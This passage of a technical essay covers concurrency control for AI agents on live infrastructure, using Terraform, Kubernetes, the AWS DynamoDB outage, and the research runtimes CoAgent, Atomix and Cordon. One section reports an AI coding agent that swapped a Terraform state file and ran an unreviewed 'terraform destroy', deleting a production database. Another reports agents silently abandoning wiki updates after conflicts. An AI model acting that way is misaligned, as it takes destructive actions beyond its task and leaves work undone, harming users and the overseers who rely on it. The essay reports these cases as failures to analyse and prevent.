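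|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent saves a plan to raise A from 200 to 300 | 300 | 200 | 41 | 200 |
| 10:10 | An engineer lowers A to 100 in the web console | 300 | 200 | 41 | 100 |
| 10:20 | The runtime applies the saved plan | 300 | 300 | 42 | 300 |

At 10:20, the plan's serial matches the record's, so Terraform accepts the plan and undoes the engineer's emergency change. The new record then matches the live system, so the next plan won't show that anything went wrong.

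Running `terraform plan` again at 10:15 would have shown that A was now 100, but it would not have made the saved plan stale. HashiCorp's *Run a refresh-only operation* explains that planning refreshes the state only in memory. The record changes only when somebody completes an apply. If the engineer had applied a refresh-only plan, which updates the record without touching the live system, the serial would have risen to 42 and Terraform would have rejected the agent's plan.

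The provider, the plug-in that connects Terraform to a cloud service, could also catch the change. Terraform's developer documentation describes reading each live object before planning, but not reading it again before the write. The provider receives the values from the earlier read. If the cloud service supports conditional writes, the provider could send a version token from that read, and the service could refuse the write if the object had changed since. The documented rules for providers don't require this, so a team would have to test each type of resource it cares about.

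The same documentation says Terraform is normally meant to have exclusive control of the objects it manages. HashiCorp advises teams that skip approval to make sure nobody can change the infrastructure outside Terraform. This restriction would also have prevented the overwrite in the example, though an engineer may need direct access in an emergency.

Making a new plan just before applying it narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Terraform also has to read the live system correctly when it makes the plan. The `-refresh=false` option speeds up planning by skipping this read, so Terraform ignores any changes made outside it. Even a normal read can miss some changes, because certain settings are write-only and the provider can't retrieve their current values.

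### Preconditions in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, which runs containers across a cluster of machines, offers more control over individual writes. Its API server stores the cluster's configuration as objects, such as a ConfigMap, which holds settings, or a Deployment, which specifies how many copies of a program to run. Programs called controllers then adjust the cluster to match.

Every Kubernetes object has a `resourceVersion`, a version token that changes whenever the object does. The documentation says that a client replacing a whole object with a `PUT` request should include the version it read. If somebody has changed the object since, the server rejects the request with status 409, "Conflict". The client then has to read the object again and decide whether its change still makes sense.

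A patch changes only part of an object and doesn't need a version. Without one, it can silently overwrite a newer value in the same field. A client can add the `resourceVersion` to a patch, or use a format called JSON Patch to test particular fields:

```json
[
  {"op": "test",    "path": "/data/pool_a", "value": "200"},
  {"op": "test",    "path": "/data/pool_b", "value": "200"},
  {"op": "replace", "path": "/data/pool_a", "value": "300"}
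]
```

If both pools are in one ConfigMap, this patch raises A only if both are still 200, so it protects the connection limit. It ignores harmless edits to other fields, as a predicate guard should. But the tests can only check for equality, so the server would also reject the patch if somebody had lowered B to 150, even though that would leave more room for A.

Server-side apply tracks which manager owns each field. A client sends the fields it wants to set and names itself as their manager. Kubernetes' *Server-Side Apply* explains that the server reports a conflict if another manager owns one of those fields and has given it a different value. In the pool example, the engineer's edit would make the engineer's tool the owner of A, so the agent's later attempt to set A to 300 would fail.

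This check depends on who owns the field, so it can miss a change made under the same manager name. All people and agents that keep the default name for server-side apply in the command-line tool `kubectl`, which is "kubectl", count as one manager. The check also covers only the fields in the request, so an agent that sends only A gets no conflict if the engineer raises B instead. A client can override any conflict with the `force` option, which overwrites the value and takes ownership of the field. Kubernetes strongly recommends this for controllers that own the objects they manage, but it's a risky default for an agent that hasn't looked at the conflict.

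| Update | What the server checks | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| `PUT` or patch with `resourceVersion` | The object hasn't changed | Another object the decision relied on has changed |
| JSON Patch with tests | The tested fields have the expected values | An untested field has changed |
| Patch without a version or test | Nothing about earlier changes | It overwrites a newer value |
| Server-side apply | No other manager owns a field with a different value | Somebody used the same manager name, or changed another field |
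| Forced server-side apply | Ownership doesn't block the write | It overwrites another manager's value |
| Older, client-side `kubectl apply` | No field ownership | It can overwrite other people's changes without warning |

Handing a field from one manager to another can create a check-use gap. The Kubernetes documentation describes a Deployment with three copies of a web server. A user turns on an autoscaler, which adjusts the number of copies, and then removes that number from the configuration so that the configuration and the autoscaler don't both set it. If the autoscaler hasn't yet written to the field, no other manager owns it, and Kubernetes resets it to the default of one copy.

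The simple fix is to leave the number in place until an apply produces a conflict, which shows that the autoscaler now owns the field. The number can then be removed safely. An agent should not check only that the autoscaler exists, because it may not own the field yet.

### Dry runs and rules across several objects

A Kubernetes dry run sends a proposed change through the usual checks, including the cluster's policy checks, but stops before storing it. It can reveal an invalid field or a policy that forbids the change, but it doesn't reserve anything or keep the object from changing afterwards.

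A runtime can still make good use of a dry run. It reads the object, notes its `resourceVersion`, tries the change as a dry run, and then sends the real request with that version. The server runs the policy checks again on the real request and refuses it if the object has changed. The version has to come from the original read, because Kubernetes warns clients not to rely on the `resourceVersion` in a dry run's response.

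None of these checks protects a rule that spans several objects. If pools A and B are in separate ConfigMaps, an agent can raise A while an engineer raises B, and both version checks will pass. This is write skew, and Kubernetes can't prevent it with a transaction because each update request covers only one object. `kubectl` applies a directory of files as a series of requests, so a failure halfway through can leave only some of the objects changed.

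Putting both pools in one ConfigMap prevents the write skew if every writer makes its update conditional on the ConfigMap's version or on the values of both fields. Otherwise, writers need a shared reservation or lock, as with the connection budget.

Stale reads are also more dangerous when a decision spans several objects. To reduce the load on the main data store, a client can set `resourceVersion=0`, which lets Kubernetes return any available version of an object, even one older than the client has already seen. The server rejects an attempt to replace that object using the old version number. But if an agent relies on the stale read to change a different object, the server won't detect the problem, because it checks only the version of the object being changed.

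### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

The DynamoDB outage at Amazon's cloud service, AWS, on 19 and 20 October 2025 involved conventional automation without AI. Readers can follow the failure step by step in the account AWS published.

Programs connect to DynamoDB, AWS's database service, using names called endpoints, which DNS translates into network addresses. Each endpoint has load balancers, which spread traffic across servers. AWS used two components to keep the addresses current. The DNS Planner regularly produced a new plan listing each endpoint's load balancers and how much traffic each balancer should receive. The DNS Enactor applied the plan through Route 53, AWS's DNS service. Three Enactors ran independently in separate zones so that one could continue if another failed.

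Each Enactor checked once, before it began, that its plan was newer than the one already applied. It then updated the endpoints one at a time, each in a transaction, and retried if another Enactor was updating the same endpoint. The table below uses invented plan numbers to show what happened to the regional endpoint.

| Step | Delayed Enactor | Faster Enactor | Plan at the regional endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
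| 1 | Checks that plan 100 is newer than plan 99 | | 99 |
| 2 | Keeps retrying updates to other endpoints | Applies plan 110 to every endpoint | 110 |
| 3 | Applies plan 100 | Starts cleaning up old plans | 100 |
| 4 | | Deletes plan 100 because it is many generations old | None |

The transactions ensured that each endpoint received a consistent plan, but they didn't check whether that plan was still newer than the one it replaced. The missing check belongs inside each endpoint's transaction:

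```
if new plan number > endpoint's current plan number:
    install the new plan and store its number
else:
    refuse
```

At step 3, this check would have refused the old plan because 100 is not greater than 110. The check uses the plan number much like a fencing token. The right condition depends on the operation. Because each plan completely replaces the previous one, an Enactor only needs the endpoint's current plan to be older than its own, even if the endpoint has changed since the Enactor's check. AWS said it would fix the race before turning the automation back on, but it didn't specify how.

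The clean-up process had a related weakness. It chose which plans to delete by age, although an old plan could be in use again. If the deletion had also required that no endpoint was using the plan, the regional endpoint would have kept plan 100's addresses. Some might have been out of date, but the endpoint would not have been empty. The process would also have to check that condition atomically with the deletion.

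Deleting the active plan removed every address for the regional endpoint at 11:48 PM Pacific time. It also left the system in an inconsistent state that kept all three Enactors from applying later plans, so operators had to repair it by hand. They restored the DNS information at 2:25 AM, and customers could connect again by 2:40 AM as old cached records expired. But the failure had already spread to other services, and the event did not end until 2:20 PM, more than 14 hours after it began.

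### A production database deleted by an agent

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, the software engineer Alexey Grigorev describes how an AI agent he was using deleted infrastructure in February 2026. He was setting up a new website with Claude Code. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he added it to the Terraform setup that already managed a live course platform, although Claude advised keeping the two separate.

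Grigorev had moved to a new computer and left Terraform's state file on the old one. Terraform had no record of the existing platform, so it planned to create everything from scratch. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the run, but Terraform had already created some duplicates.

He asked the agent to find and delete only the duplicates, using AWS's command-line tool. Meanwhile, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the older one. It then switched to `terraform destroy`, arguing that this would be a cleaner way to remove resources Terraform had created. The older state file listed the live platform, so Terraform deleted the platform's database, network and load balancers. The database's automated snapshots disappeared as well.

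When the state file was missing, Terraform's plan was wrong from the start because it was based on a wrong snapshot. The live platform didn't change between the agent's first plan and its attempt to apply it, so a guard that only checked for changes since the plan was made would have allowed the plan. In the DynamoDB outage, the Enactor's first check was correct, but a later change made it out of date.

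The deletion is harder to classify because nobody else changed the live system, and the older state file described the platform accurately. The agent itself swapped the state file, which determined what "destroy" would delete. A saved plan might have prevented this. The state file on the new computer was created from scratch, so it should have had a different lineage from the older one. If the agent had saved a plan to destroy the duplicates before swapping the files, Terraform would have refused to apply it afterwards. Instead, the destroy command made a new plan from the older file and carried it out without a review. That plan's list of resources would have included the production database.

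Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to the setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake explains the duplicates, but deleting the live platform also required the swapped state file and an unreviewed command.

AWS restored the database about 24 hours later from a snapshot that Grigorev couldn't see in his own account. One recovered table had 1,943,200 rows. Grigorev then moved the state file to shared online storage, so that switching computers can't leave Terraform without a record. He also turned on deletion protection, which makes AWS refuse to delete the database until somebody turns the protection off. This works even if the agent has the wrong state file, because AWS checks the setting when the deletion request arrives. An agent with sufficient permissions could still turn the protection off first. Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

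### Staged rollout and rollback

In a staged rollout, a team applies a change to a small part of a system, watches for problems, and then extends it to the rest. If a bad setting goes to 50 of 1,000 servers first and causes obvious errors, the team can stop before it reaches the other 950. This limits the damage, but the first 50 servers still receive the bad setting because a staged rollout doesn't make the original check valid.

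After the outage, AWS said it would add a limit of this kind, capping how much capacity a single load balancer could remove when health check failures shift traffic away from a zone. During the outage, new servers had failed health checks because their network settings had not arrived yet, so the load-balancing service kept removing working capacity. The limit would reduce the effect of a wrong health check but would not correct the check itself.

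Some changes can't be tried on a small share of the system. A regional service may have only one DNS name, so a change to it affects the whole region, and an agent can't test deleting a database by deleting 5% of it. A gradual rollout can also miss problems that appear late. A connection pool that is too large may work normally until traffic rises, and by then the setting may have been applied everywhere.

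A staged rollout can also lengthen the check-use gap. If the runtime checks the system once and then takes three hours to update every group of servers, the last group receives a change based on three-hour-old information. The delayed DNS Enactor had the same problem as it moved through its endpoints. Each stage therefore needs its own commit guard.

A rollback, which restores an earlier version, is also a write and can overwrite newer changes. Suppose a rollout raises pool A from 200 to 300 and the database begins to fail. An engineer lowers A to 100, but an automatic rollback then restores the original 200, doubling the engineer's setting. To prevent this, the system should roll A back only if A is still at the version the rollout wrote.

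Some tools leave rollback to the user. KodeKloud, a training site, notes that `terraform apply` doesn't automatically reverse failed operations. If the third of five changes fails, the first two can remain in place, and the team needs a new plan based on the system's current state.

Restoring the old configuration may not end the damage either. While DynamoDB was unreachable, the software that manages AWS's physical servers lost its leases on many of them, which it needed to start new virtual machines on those servers. When the database came back at 2:25 AM, the software tried to renew so many leases at once that they expired again before it could finish. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart parts of the system, and launches of new virtual machines didn't fully return to normal until 1:50 PM.

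## Long tasks, several agents and effects that cannot be undone

An agent that repairs a cluster or restructures a codebase may work for an hour and make dozens of changes. Database methods can still keep such a task consistent, but they become inefficient because their designers assumed that a transaction takes milliseconds and that redoing one takes almost no work.

Under two-phase locking, a transaction locks each record before it reads or writes it and keeps all its locks until it commits. If an agent's transaction runs for an hour, everyone else who needs those records waits for up to an hour. Optimistic concurrency control (OCC) avoids the wait, but a failed validation discards the whole attempt, including model calls already paid for.

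The cost of retrying rises very quickly with the length of the task. If relevant changes arrive at random at rate *r*, an attempt of length *T* meets none with probability e^(−*rT*), so the agent needs e^(*rT*) attempts on average. With one relevant change every ten minutes:

| Length of an attempt | Chance of no conflict | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 90% | 1.1 |
| 10 minutes | 37% | 2.7 |
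| 60 minutes | 0.25% | 403 |

Agents make conflicts more likely because they read widely. An agent that searches a whole repository or lists every object in a cluster has a very large read set, and other people's changes to anything in that set count as conflicts.

One remedy is to validate smaller pieces of work. Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, treat each cycle of exploring, executing and validating as a unit that either commits or retries. If an hour's task splits into twelve five-minute units, each needs about 1.65 attempts, and the whole task takes about 99 minutes instead of more than two weeks. However, later units rely on facts that earlier ones read, and those facts can change after the earlier units have committed.

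Retries add little overhead when operations are short. In 155 paired sessions with GPT-4o mini, *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* found that optimistic validation required about one extra model response per aborted operation, or about 11% more tokens at an abort rate of 10%. However, each abort wasted only a single response rather than an hour of accumulated work.

Live systems, such as a running cluster or an outside payment service, often don't let an agent work on a private copy or undo its writes. This is a problem because optimistic concurrency control (OCC) relies on private copies, and two-phase locking has to undo writes to break a deadlock.

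### Groups of agents at Cursor and Chroma

Cursor, which makes a coding tool of the same name, ran into these problems in 2026 when it put hundreds of agents on single projects. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a first design in which all agents had equal status. Each agent checked a shared file to see what the others were doing, took a lock, claimed a task and updated its status.

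Agents held the locks too long or did not release them. Some failed while holding a lock, some tried to take a lock they already had, and some changed the file without taking the lock. Even when the locks worked, twenty agents did only as much work as two or three. A runtime that managed the locks itself could have prevented the unreleased locks and the unlocked writes, but agents would still have had to wait for each other.

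Cursor then switched to optimistic concurrency control, under which a write failed if the state had changed since the agent last read it. This was simpler and more robust, but the agents became risk-averse. They made small, safe edits and none took on the hard problems, so work continued for long periods without progress.

Dividing the roles helped more. Planner agents created tasks, worker agents completed them without coordinating with each other, and a judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. With this arrangement, hundreds of workers pushed to one branch with few conflicts, and in about a week they wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser. Lin also removed an agent that was meant to integrate the agents' work, because it had become a bottleneck.

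Some of the conflicts moved up to the planners. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that in a later version two planners sometimes built the same thing in different places without knowing it, while planners that knew about each other blocked one another with competing edits. Cursor came to rely on the compiler to spread design changes. Code that depended on the old design stopped building, and each agent that hit such an error read the attached explanation and updated its own part. This works for dependencies a compiler can detect, but not for others, such as a connection limit.

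Agents' reads need to be tracked even when their tasks are in the right order. Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027), in *Tracking State Footprints*, had one agent remove an outdated argument from a core class in the Django web framework, after which three others updated the code that used it. The first agent also deleted a stored attribute. One of the later agents was working on code that read it, and the plan didn't list that dependency. Each agent completed its own task, but the merged code failed its tests.

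Running independent tasks in parallel took about 40% less time than running everything in sequence, but it produced errors like this one. After the planner reviewed the failed run and added the missing dependencies, the plan succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as the sequential one.

Chroma, a database company, chose to give up atomicity instead. Its agents maintain a shared wiki, and a batch of updates can take several minutes. Escriva explains in *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* that an agent locks each page when it first reads it. If an older batch needs that page, the runtime interrupts the newer batch and restarts it later, but keeps its finished edits. On the retry, the agent reads the wiki, sees what it has already done and continues from there.

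Keeping half-finished work is reasonable for a wiki, where a correct paragraph is useful even if the next page is still out of date, but it would be a bad rule for a transfer between two accounts.

### The canary built from a faulty image

Lyu and colleagues, who built CoAgent, recorded a conflict on a live Kubernetes cluster between two agents that never wrote to the same object. A faulty rollout had left three services, including one called `geo`, running a bad container image. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary for `geo`, a second copy of the service that takes a small share of traffic before a wider release. The canary was supposed to use the same image as `geo`.

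| Time | Event | Image of `geo` | Image of the canary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A lists the services and finds three to repair | Bad | – |
| 4.5 s | B reads the image of `geo` | Bad | – |
| 6.1 s | B creates the canary with that image | Bad | Bad |
| 8.2 s | A repairs `geo` and the other two | Good | Bad |

Both agents reported success, but the canary ended up with a bad image only because their work overlapped. If A had finished before B started, B would have copied the good image. If B had finished before A started, A's list would have included the canary as a fourth service to repair. The canary had no running copies yet, so the fault would not have been visible until the next release sent customers to it.

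This is write skew involving a new object. A's list should have included the canary that B created, and B relied on an image that A changed. Assigning the agents separate objects to write, as some coding tools do with files, would not have helped, because they were already writing to different ones.

Lyu and colleagues argue that no stronger model would have acted differently, since every step was correct when the agent took it. That is true of the steps in the table, but A's closing check listed the new canary, and A decided it was outside the incident. A more suspicious agent might have looked at the canary's image.

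### CoAgent's ordering and notifications

CoAgent lets agents run at the same time and repairs conflicts as they appear. Its protocol works as follows:

1. The runtime ranks the agents when they start. The final result should match running them one at a time in that order.
2. Every tool declares what it reads and writes. A tool that makes a reversible change also supplies a way to undo it.
3. When an agent reads something, the runtime returns the value that includes changes by earlier-ranked agents and leaves out changes by later-ranked ones.
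4. Writes take effect immediately. If an earlier-ranked agent's write arrives after a later-ranked agent has changed the same object, the runtime puts the two in the right order. Where the later-ranked write would have replaced the value anyway, the runtime only records the late one. Otherwise it undoes the later-ranked write, makes the late one and reapplies the other.
5. If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, the runtime sends the later-ranked agent the new value before its next model call. The model decides whether the change matters and repairs the affected part of its work.
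6. The runtime holds back actions that nobody can undo until all earlier-ranked agents have committed.

Notifications go only from earlier-ranked agents to later-ranked ones, because two-way notifications might never stop. Suppose *x* and *y* are both 8, agent A has to set *x* to half of *y*, and agent B has to set *y* to half of *x*. Both write 4. If each is then notified of the other's change, both write 2, then 1, and so on without end. If A is ranked first, only B is notified, so A keeps *x* = 4 and B sets *y* to 2. This is the same result as running A and then B.

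In the canary case, the runtime notified B that `geo` had a new image. B reread it, found that only the canary's image was wrong, and corrected that one field 6.4 seconds after A's repair.

The ten test workloads came from benchmarks for office work and cluster maintenance. Lyu and colleagues added a second agent to each workload, with a task chosen to conflict with the first agent's, and ran each method ten times per workload with the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. The table shows the results of the canary run and the averages over all ten workloads.

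| Method | Canary run | Final canary | Speed, ten workloads | Tokens, ten workloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 s | Good | 1× | 1× |
| No coordination | 31.8 s | Bad | About 1.5× | About 1× |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 s | Good | 1.04× | Above 1× |
| OCC | 63.7 s | Good | 0.93× | 1.83× |
| CoAgent | 32.8 s | Good | 1.4× | 1.15× |

Without coordination, only 13% of trials ended correctly. CoAgent came within 5% of running the agents one at a time. Locking and OCC also prevented most errors, but they lost nearly all the benefit of running in parallel. Locking produced 0.81 deadlocks per trial, because both agents took read locks on many objects at the start and each then needed to write something the other had locked. OCC aborted an agent 0.95 times per trial. In the canary run, it discarded about 32 seconds of B's work because one field was wrong.

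The pairs were built to conflict, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary tasks would conflict. Also, only two agents worked at a time.

Declaring what a tool reads and writes is difficult when the agent uses a command line, because one command can read or change almost anything. CoAgent gives this job to a separate agent that can read the target system but can't change it. Over 71 cluster-maintenance tasks, this agent built a library of 25 tools. Twelve of them make changes, and all 12 have a working undo. Agents using the library completed 63 tasks, compared with 45 for agents with a plain command line. Traces suggest that agents also used the list of tools as a checklist of things to inspect, so better conflict control doesn't account for the whole gain.

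### Leaving the judgement to the model

CoAgent's proof of serializability assumes that an agent notified of a change correctly decides whether the change matters and repairs everything that depended on it. In 5 of the 100 trials, the model received the notice but wrongly decided that it was irrelevant.

That rate is for one inexpensive model, and with 100 trials the true rate could plausibly be between about 2% and 11%. Stronger models would probably do better. In Santos-Grueiro's tests of withdrawn approvals, the best models almost always stopped when they received a notice. But small error rates add up over a long task. If a model has an independent 5% chance of misjudging each notice that matters, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of making at least one mistake in 20 such notices.

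If an agent misjudges a notice, nothing in CoAgent stops it from acting on the old value. A runtime that refuses stale writes prevents this, but it wastes more work, and agents sometimes give up when a write is refused. Chroma's first wiki used Git to detect conflicts, and Escriva describes eight cases in which an agent then abandoned its update. One of those updates was unnecessary, but in the other seven cases the agent gave up after a conflict or a demand to reread the page, with explanations such as "Rather than fight the merge, let me just skip the root page update." No bad write got through, but the wiki lacked information it should have had.

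The two approaches work well together. A notice in the middle of a task lets the agent repair its work with little extra effort, and a commit guard that retests the premises catches cases where the agent ignored the notice. For the canary, the guard belongs at the point where the release system sends it traffic. The system can then refuse to send traffic unless the canary's image matches that of `geo`. Someone has to write that rule in advance, but it then applies regardless of what either agent assumed.

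### Effects that can and cannot be taken back

A guard is most valuable before an action that nobody can undo. Effects fall roughly into three classes:

| Class | Example | Remedy if the task fails | What the remedy leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | An edit to a database record | Restore the old value | Decisions by anyone who read the new value |
| Compensatable | A hotel booking | Cancel it | A cancellation fee, and guests who found the hotel full |
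| Irreversible | A sent email | Send a correction | A recipient who has read the first message |

An undo often has to be prepared in advance. Once an agent has deleted a database, there is nothing left to rebuild it from, so CoAgent's tool for deleting databases saves the structure and rows first. The undo is also a write, so it needs a condition that checks for later changes, just as rolling back a connection pool does when an engineer has since changed it.

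Compensation means taking a new action to make up for an earlier one. It repairs the final state, but others can see the intermediate state and act on it, so it provides no isolation. Suppose the two connection pools are both at 200. Agent 1 raises A to 300 as the first step of a longer task. Agent 2 reads A = 300, concludes there is no room to raise B, and tells the on-call engineer to buy a larger database. Agent 1's task then fails, and the runtime puts A back to 200. Both pools are now correct, but the engineer is still buying an unnecessary database.

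*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* defines a causal cascade as an operation that survives even though it depended, directly or through others, on an operation that was later aborted. A runtime can prevent this by recording dependencies and aborting the dependent operations too. In 120 live sessions with three families of models, supervisor agents withdrew plans that other agents had already used. The runtime with tracking prevented the anomaly in all 120 sessions, while the version without tracking allowed it. Tracking wouldn't have helped if a dependent agent had already sent an email, because that can't be undone.

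### Atomix

Instead of cleaning up afterwards, a runtime can delay an effect until it has established that the effect should stand. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that books a flight, a hotel and a car, then sends a confirmation email. Atomix makes the bookings immediately because the agent needs real confirmations to continue. It holds the email in a queue and notifies the agent that the email is waiting. If the flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the others and discards the email.

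The email can leave once three things have happened. First, the agent's work has to be complete. The orchestrator then seals the transaction, and no further reads or effects can join it. Second, earlier work on the same resources must have finished. Each transaction has a number *e*(*T*), and each resource *r* has a marker called a frontier. The orchestrator moves the frontier up to a number only when every lower-numbered transaction that uses that resource has committed or aborted. A transaction *T* can commit only if

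frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* read or affected.

Suppose transactions 7 and 9 both use a hotel booking, while transaction 8 uses only a car booking. If 9 finishes first, it has to wait for 7 but not for 8. The third requirement is that nothing 9 read has changed. If 7 changed the booking after 9 read it, Atomix aborts 9 so that it can start again.

One test included 500 emails that should not have been sent, for instance because a step had failed or the agent had read stale data. Atomix let none of them through, compensation alone let through 400, and restoring the agent from a checkpoint let through 200. Every method delivered all 500 legitimate emails. Two older techniques also stopped every invalid email, but only after developers had written special code for the email tool.

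In another test, four agents worked on the same shop orders. Without coordination, they broke the consistency rule about five times per run. A lock around each tool call made practically no difference, because the agent released it between reading the order and changing it. There were no violations with Atomix, optimistic concurrency control (OCC) or a lock held for the whole task.

When the researchers made 30% of tool calls fail, Atomix completed 57% of 30 customer-service tasks without leaving duplicate or leftover effects. Most alternatives completed 0% to 7%, but restoring from checkpoints reached 53%, a statistical tie with Atomix. Atomix and OCC also tied in a test that combined faults and contention, with 84% and 82% at the lower fault rate. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore have a good case for holding back emails, but a weaker one for preferring Atomix to OCC when every effect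 can be undone.

Atomix depends on accurate adapters, the small pieces of code that describe each tool. In 200 trials in which the adapters left out some of the affected resources, it allowed 66 violations. When the researchers labelled emails as reversible, 300 of the 500 invalid emails were sent.

### Cordon

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds back all of a task's effects and evaluates them together. In its example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them and drafts a Slack message to the team. Each step looks reasonable alone, but the message could end up containing something derived from the key.

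In the *prepare* step, Cordon applies file changes to a private copy of the workspace, which the agent can read as if the changes were real. It holds messages and other outside effects in an outbox, and records which results the agent derived from which earlier ones. In the *validate* step, it tests the complete set of changes, pending messages and derivations against the user's request, the agent's permissions and the policy. If they pass, the *commit* step moves the files into the real workspace and releases the messages. If they fail, Cordon discards the file changes and the messages.

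An unprotected agent caused the harmful outcome in all 45 test tasks. Defences modelled on existing tools prevented it in 14 tasks and detected it only afterwards in another 5, while Cordon prevented it in all 45. On ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. Cordon discarded a failed attempt in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could resume correctly in all 15 trials. Git's restore and reset commands each failed in all 15 because they left untracked files behind.

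The researchers built the 45 tasks to test protection against five kinds of risk, such as leaking secrets and deleting too many files. None of the five involves someone else changing the real workspace while the agent works, so the perfect score doesn't show that Cordon would catch a stale read.

Holding an effect back can also widen the check-use gap. An email that an agent drafts at 10:00 and the runtime releases at 11:00 may quote a price that changed at 10:30. The runtime needs to check the facts in the message before releasing it, using something like Atomix's test for stale reads. Some effects, such as a deployment, can't be held back because the agent has to see the result before it can decide what to do next.

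### A timeout after a successful commit

Suppose an agent sends a payment service a request to refund £80. The service makes the refund, but the connection fails before the reply arrives. The runtime gets only a timeout, just as it would if the request had never reached the service. If the runtime tries again, the customer may get £160.

An idempotency key solves this if the service supports it. The runtime creates a unique key for the refund before the first attempt and sends the same key with every retry. The service stores the key in the same transaction as the refund:

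```sql
BEGIN;
INSERT INTO completed_requests (key, result)
VALUES ('refund-order-42', 'refunded 80');
UPDATE orders SET refunded = 80
WHERE  id = 42 AND refunded = 0;
COMMIT;
```

The table allows each key only once. On a retry, the `INSERT` fails, and the service returns the stored result without making another refund. The service also has to roll back if the `UPDATE` changes no rows. If it saved the key in a separate transaction, a crash between the two could leave either the refund or the key saved without the other.

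The runtime should keep the key, since a model that generates a new one for each attempt gets no protection. Mraz and colleagues suggest deriving it from the task's identifier, so that an agent restarted after a crash sends the same key. The key shows only that two requests are the same, so the version token or the predicate is still needed to check that the refund is justified.

If the service doesn't accept keys, the runtime has to find out what happened before it tries again. After a crash, Cordon resends a message that may have gone out only if it has evidence that the first attempt failed. Otherwise, it marks the case for a person to examine.

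An agent can also record an action in its own notes before the action has taken effect. In an example from He and Yu, an agent records "order placed" as soon as it submits an order. The database then rejects the transaction, but the agent continues as if the goods were on their way. Their design lets the agent record the order only after it receives proof of the commit.

### Stale information passed between agents

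The stale ticket verdicts in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* came from a chain of three GPT-4o agents. A reporter writes the ticket, a triager assesses it, and an engineer resolves it. In the 3 of 100 sessions that went wrong under snapshot isolation, events ran in this order:

1. The reporter writes the first version of the ticket.
2. The triager reads it.
3. The reporter writes a second version.
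4. The triager hands its assessment to the engineer without writing anything to the shared store.

Because the triager wrote nothing, the runtime never compared what the triager had read with the second version. Locking prevented all such cases, while 33 of 100 sessions without any protection contained a stale read.

Validating the triager's read would catch these cases, but the ticket can still change while the engineer is working, so the handoff should include the ticket version it relied on, for example "urgent, based on ticket version 1". The engineer's runtime adds that version to the engineer's read set and checks it when the engineer commits a change. If *R* is the set of things an agent read, the runtime validates *R*_engineer ∪ *R*_triager.

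How much a stale value matters depends on the agent's role. The same study gave agents prompts that were identical except for one value, which was either stale or fresh. The difference never changed the decision of an agent whose output didn't depend on that value, but it always changed the decision of an agent whose job was to assess it.

Reported rates of agents acting on outdated data also vary with system design. A search of 600 recorded runs from existing multi-agent systems found no case in which an agent based a write on a shared value that another agent had changed since it was read, but few of those systems let agents read and update the same data. When three agents shared a workspace modelled on a published template, this error occurred in 90 of 100 sessions.

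### Services that share no transaction

A single task may change a repository, a database and a payment account, and no transaction covers all three. He and Yu give the example of an agent that orders parts from a certified supplier. The order goes into a database, but another organisation issues the certificate and can withdraw it without changing the document, so its hash still matches. A serializable transaction in the order database won't detect the withdrawal, and a preflight query to the issuer can miss it.

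| Aim | Possible without a shared transaction? |
|---|---|
| Avoid overwriting a newer version in one service | Yes, if that service supports conditional writes |
| Avoid a duplicate after a lost reply | Yes, if the service accepts idempotency keys |
| Send an email only after the other steps have succeeded | Yes, if the runtime controls the only way to send it |
| Keep a fact in one service true until another commits | Only if the first service offers a lock or reservation |
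| Hide a half-finished task from everyone else | No, if any step takes effect immediately |
| Make two irreversible effects both happen or neither | No, unless both services offer a tentative step |

The last row shows a limit on any runtime that works from outside the services. When a task ends with two irreversible effects, such as an email and a bank transfer, Atomix has to release one before the other. If the second keeps failing, the first can't be undone. Mohammadi and colleagues designed Atomix to stop at that point and record which effects went out, so that a person can deal with the rest. If a task has only one irreversible effect, the runtime can avoid this problem by releasing that effect last.

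Mraz and colleagues argue that the services themselves have to change. They propose that a service accept the task's identifier, let the task make its writes conditional on what it read, and specify which operations can be undone. Writes would be tentative until the task confirms them, as when an airline holds a seat for a few minutes before payment.

Tentative writes let a task hold both the flight and the hotel before confirming either. Each hold needs a time limit, like a reservation of connection capacity. If the hotel's hold expires just after the airline confirms the flight, the traveller has a ticket but no room, and must cancel the flight or find another hotel.
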